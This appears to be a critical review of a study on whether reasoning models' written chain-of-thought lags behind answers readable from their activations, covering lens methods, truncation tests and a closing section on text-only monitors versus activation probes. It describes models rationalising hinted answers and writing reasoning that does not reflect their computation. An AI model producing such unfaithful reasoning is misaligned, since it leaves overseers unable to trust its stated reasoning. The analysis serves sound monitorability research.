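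In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct option, B, a probability of at least 0.89 throughout 15 steps of a physics question, while its written calculation arrived at a speed that matched none of the options. The researchers conclude that the model "knows" the answer while its visible reasoning computes something else. But a model that favoured the letter B for some other reason would produce the same probabilities. In a separate experiment with 40 questions from the same benchmark, Llama's starting accuracy was zero, far below what guessing among four options would achieve. Either Llama almost never used what it knew when answering, or the scoring failed to record its answers.

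#### A word or a solution

The lens can also miss an answer that the model has effectively worked out. In the problem whose minimum value is 16, the signal came one step after Qwen2.5-14B had derived the decisive inequality, so it marked when the model wrote the answer rather than when it inferred it.

Earlier work gives further reason to be careful with the lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens systematically favours some words over others until the very end of the network. In two older models, its top prediction was often the last token the model had read. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes the lens's failure to decode early layers as well established. The tuned lens is meant to correct such faults by training a small conversion for each layer.

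Li and colleagues checked their readings against the tuned lens, which gave the same label on at least 99.2 per cent of steps in four combinations of model and benchmark. They also used Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a separate prompt so that the model generates text describing its content. Patchscopes matched the lens on only about 75 per cent of 8,864 steps. In nearly all the other cases, only Patchscopes found the correct answer.

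The researchers infer that the lens is conservative and that true agreement between model and text is at least as high as they report. The first inference is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow. If a more sensitive method found £21 at step 1 of the pens trace, the labels would disagree at steps 1 to 4, and BCA would fall from 0.50 to 0.33. Extra detections raise BCA only if they come after the text has stated the answer. Detections before that point lower it and make the model appear to commit sooner.

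### What a confabulated step is evidence of

In their abstract, Li and colleagues describe the 58.0 per cent as mismatches that occur after the hidden answer has already stabilised. The criterion is looser, because it requires the labels to disagree and the probability to be flat, but doesn't require the probability to be above the threshold. For example, if the text has stated the answer but its probability under the lens stays at 0.01, the step counts as confabulated even though the lens never detected a hidden answer.

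The appendix suggests that such cases may be common. About 85 per cent of confabulated steps occurred in responses that did not meet the criterion for premature convergence. The researchers take this to show that confabulation is a separate phenomenon and not a by-product of early commitment. But if the answer becomes readable, stays readable through a step that changes nothing, and only then appears in the text, the gap is at least 2 and the response also counts as premature convergence. Most of the 85 per cent must therefore come from other situations. The answer may have appeared in the text before the lens detected it, the correct answer may never have appeared there, or the readout may have fluctuated.

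Two results point to the first of these. On MMLU-Pro, 99.4 per cent of confabulated steps came without premature convergence, and the typical gap there was negative, so the text was ahead of the lens. In Gemma 3 27B, a built-in limit on output scores compresses the probabilities. All 5,880 of its mismatches counted as confabulated, and none of its responses showed premature convergence. Li and colleagues call this an artefact of that model, and leaving the model out lowers the overall confabulated share only to 56.5 per cent. The Gemma result still shows that when a readout barely moves, every mismatch is counted as a confabulated step.

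Against this, the researchers examined 1,704 confabulated steps from 314 responses and found that the correct answer had an average probability of 0.85, so it was usually readable while the text continued. However, the sample covers less than 2 per cent of all confabulated steps, and its main finding is partly circular. The researchers stress that the leading answer never changed during these steps, and argue that genuine checking would sometimes have led to a revision. But a revision would normally have changed the probability by more than 0.02, which would have stopped the step from counting as confabulated, so the sample was very unlikely to include one.

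### Cutting and replacing the flagged text

Two experiments test more directly whether confabulated steps contribute to the answer. Both use "pure" responses, in which only one of the five detectors gave a strong signal.

In paired truncation, Li and colleagues cut a trace at the confabulated step with the highest answer probability and made the model answer. They repeated this on the same trace at a neighbouring step, one or two positions away, and at a random step. Over 2,088 responses, accuracy at the confabulated step was 2.8 percentage points higher than at the neighbouring step and 7.8 points higher than at the random step. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain these gaps, because all three cuts come from the same response.

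The main text reports the larger figure, but the neighbour is the fairer control. The researchers chose the flagged step because the correct answer was most probable there, so it ought to beat a random position. The results against the neighbouring step also vary a good deal:

| Benchmark | Responses | Difference in accuracy (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | 39 | +10.3 | 0.04 |
| Logical deduction | 400 | +8.0 | 0.004 |
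| Object tracking | 325 | +7.7 | 0.003 |
| MMLU-Pro | 400 | +4.5 | 0.003 |
| MATH-500 | 363 | −0.3 | 0.90 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 161 | −0.6 | 0.74 |
| PrOntoQA | 400 | −4.5 | 0.10 |

On MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, there was no detectable difference between the two cuts. Li and colleagues suggest that on such tasks the model is still computing at the flagged step, so the cut removes useful work. That may be right, but there would also be no difference if both cuts were harmless. Comparing the accuracy after each cut with the accuracy after the full trace would distinguish the two explanations and show more clearly whether the later text was needed anywhere.

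In the same experiment, cuts at hidden-reasoning steps gave accuracy 4.6 points higher than cuts at the neighbouring step. The researchers had predicted lower accuracy, because a large jump in probability seemed to mark important computation. They now think many of these jumps mark the point where the model has fully committed to an answer. Contradictory states appeared alone in only 38 responses, too few to support a conclusion.

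In the donor-corruption test, the researchers replaced the words of one confabulated step with text of the same length from another response, left the rest of the trace in place, and then asked for the answer. Over 1,733 responses, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2.0 when they replaced a neighbouring step and 2.1 when they replaced a random one. They conclude that the model actively ignores the confabulated steps.

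The gap of just under 2 points is statistically significant, but replacing almost any single step made little difference. The later steps remained, and many may have restated the answer or repeated the lost information. On PrOntoQA, however, replacing a flagged step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. So on tasks where each deduction depends on the one before, the label does not reliably identify text that a model can do without.

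Li and colleagues also removed the direction associated with the answer token from the model's activations. The effect was strongest for the 32B distilled model on ProsQA, where the removal changed whether the answer was correct in 11 of 20 responses (55 per cent). They take this as evidence that the signal has a causal role. However, some of the altered responses had degenerated into repeated fragments such as "umpusumpus", so part of the effect may come from damaging the model's ability to write a creature's name.

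These experiments support the limited claim that the correct answer often becomes readable before or after the text states it. Premature convergence, the type most relevant to early answers, gave a strong signal in about 18 per cent of the 12,004 responses, and Li and colleagues found it in 44 per cent of the 32B distilled model's responses. On some simpler tasks, text after an early reading appears to add little. The study does not establish that an answer was final once it was readable through the lens. For responses that end in a wrong answer, it doesn't show when the model reached that answer.

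In Parekh and Goyal's terms, the study concerns temporal faithfulness, which a trace loses when it continues after the answer could already be extracted. They distinguish this from logical faithfulness, which is whether the argument holds, and causal faithfulness, which is whether the visible steps drove the computation. A valid proof can therefore fail the temporal test if it ends with a long restatement.

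### Does reasoning help most where the labels disagree?

Li and colleagues go further and claim that reasoning often helps most where the text is least reliable about when the model reached its answer. Across 35 combinations of five models and seven benchmarks, BCA correlated at −0.42 with the accuracy gained from reasoning (p = 0.012).

The link depends on one benchmark, ProsQA. Without it, the correlation is +0.09 (p = 0.61). Even with ProsQA included, a rank correlation, which gives less weight to extreme values, is −0.25 and not statistically significant. The researchers defend ProsQA as the clearest case of the trade-off, since the models scored close to zero on it without a trace and above 94 per cent with one, while BCA stayed below 0.35. But ProsQA is only one kind of task, so it can't support a general claim about where reasoning helps.

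In one ProsQA example, the readout puts the answer's probability above 0.8 from the first step, and the trace then runs for more than 30 further steps. It is odd that a model would have the answer after one step if the models can answer hardly any of these questions without a trace.

One explanation is that the lens was reading a fragment that several invented names share. When the researchers removed the answer direction in another ProsQA response, the model wrote "impu" for "impus" and "wumpu" for "wumpus", so the direction evidently affected more than one name. Scalena and colleagues discard any trace in which two answers begin with the same token, to prevent such false confidence.

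### Reading the text against reading the activations

A monitor that sees only the text would be at a disadvantage if the activations reveal the answer before the text does. Li and colleagues tried to measure this disadvantage using three language models as judges. In the main text they write that the judges, given only the trace, labelled 82 per cent of cases as premature convergence rather than confabulated steps. They infer that many steps written after commitment still look like normal reasoning.

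According to the appendix, the judges also received summary signals from the detection pipeline, so the experiment didn't test what a reader can tell from the text alone. The judges' five labels add up to 100 per cent, so they called no case normal. Premature convergence means that the model had its answer early, which is close to what the judges supposedly missed. As the researchers partly accept, much of the disagreement arises because a judge gave each response one label while the detectors counted every step. Three human annotators labelled another 100 cases and agreed fairly well with one another, but they too saw a summary of the probabilities, and all three were authors of the paper.

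In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) make a cleaner comparison. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with a hint and kept the responses whose traces contained no keyword for the hint. For responses that ended on the hinted option, the task was to tell whether the model would have chosen it without the hint. The monitor, GPT-5-nano, read the prompt, the whole trace, the answer and a description of how the hint worked. A probe that read the model's activations before the trace began did about as well, and a probe at the end of the trace did better, though only slightly for Llama.

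The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples with the same kinds of hint and GPT-5-nano is a small model. An early prediction also doesn't prove that the answer was fixed early. A probe might detect that the model is unsure about the question and therefore likely to follow any hint.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) notes that other recent studies also recover more from internal states than from the text. The size of the advantage depends on how well the text is read. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the internal states at the first step predicted whether the reasoning would succeed with an AUC of 0.787, about 0.2 higher than a classifier that used the word frequencies in that step. A language model that understood the step might have done better than the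 classifier.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also measured how well a probe could recover the hinted option at different points in the trace. In Qwen-3-8B, on MMLU questions with an expert's suggestion, accuracy at one layer was 99 per cent at the start, fell to nearly the 25 per cent expected by chance in the middle, and rose to 95 per cent at the end. The hint stayed in the prompt, so the model could attend to it throughout. If answers behave the same way, a readout that fails to recover the answer in the middle of a trace may have been taken at the wrong token, and an answer that seems to arrive late may have been available from the start.
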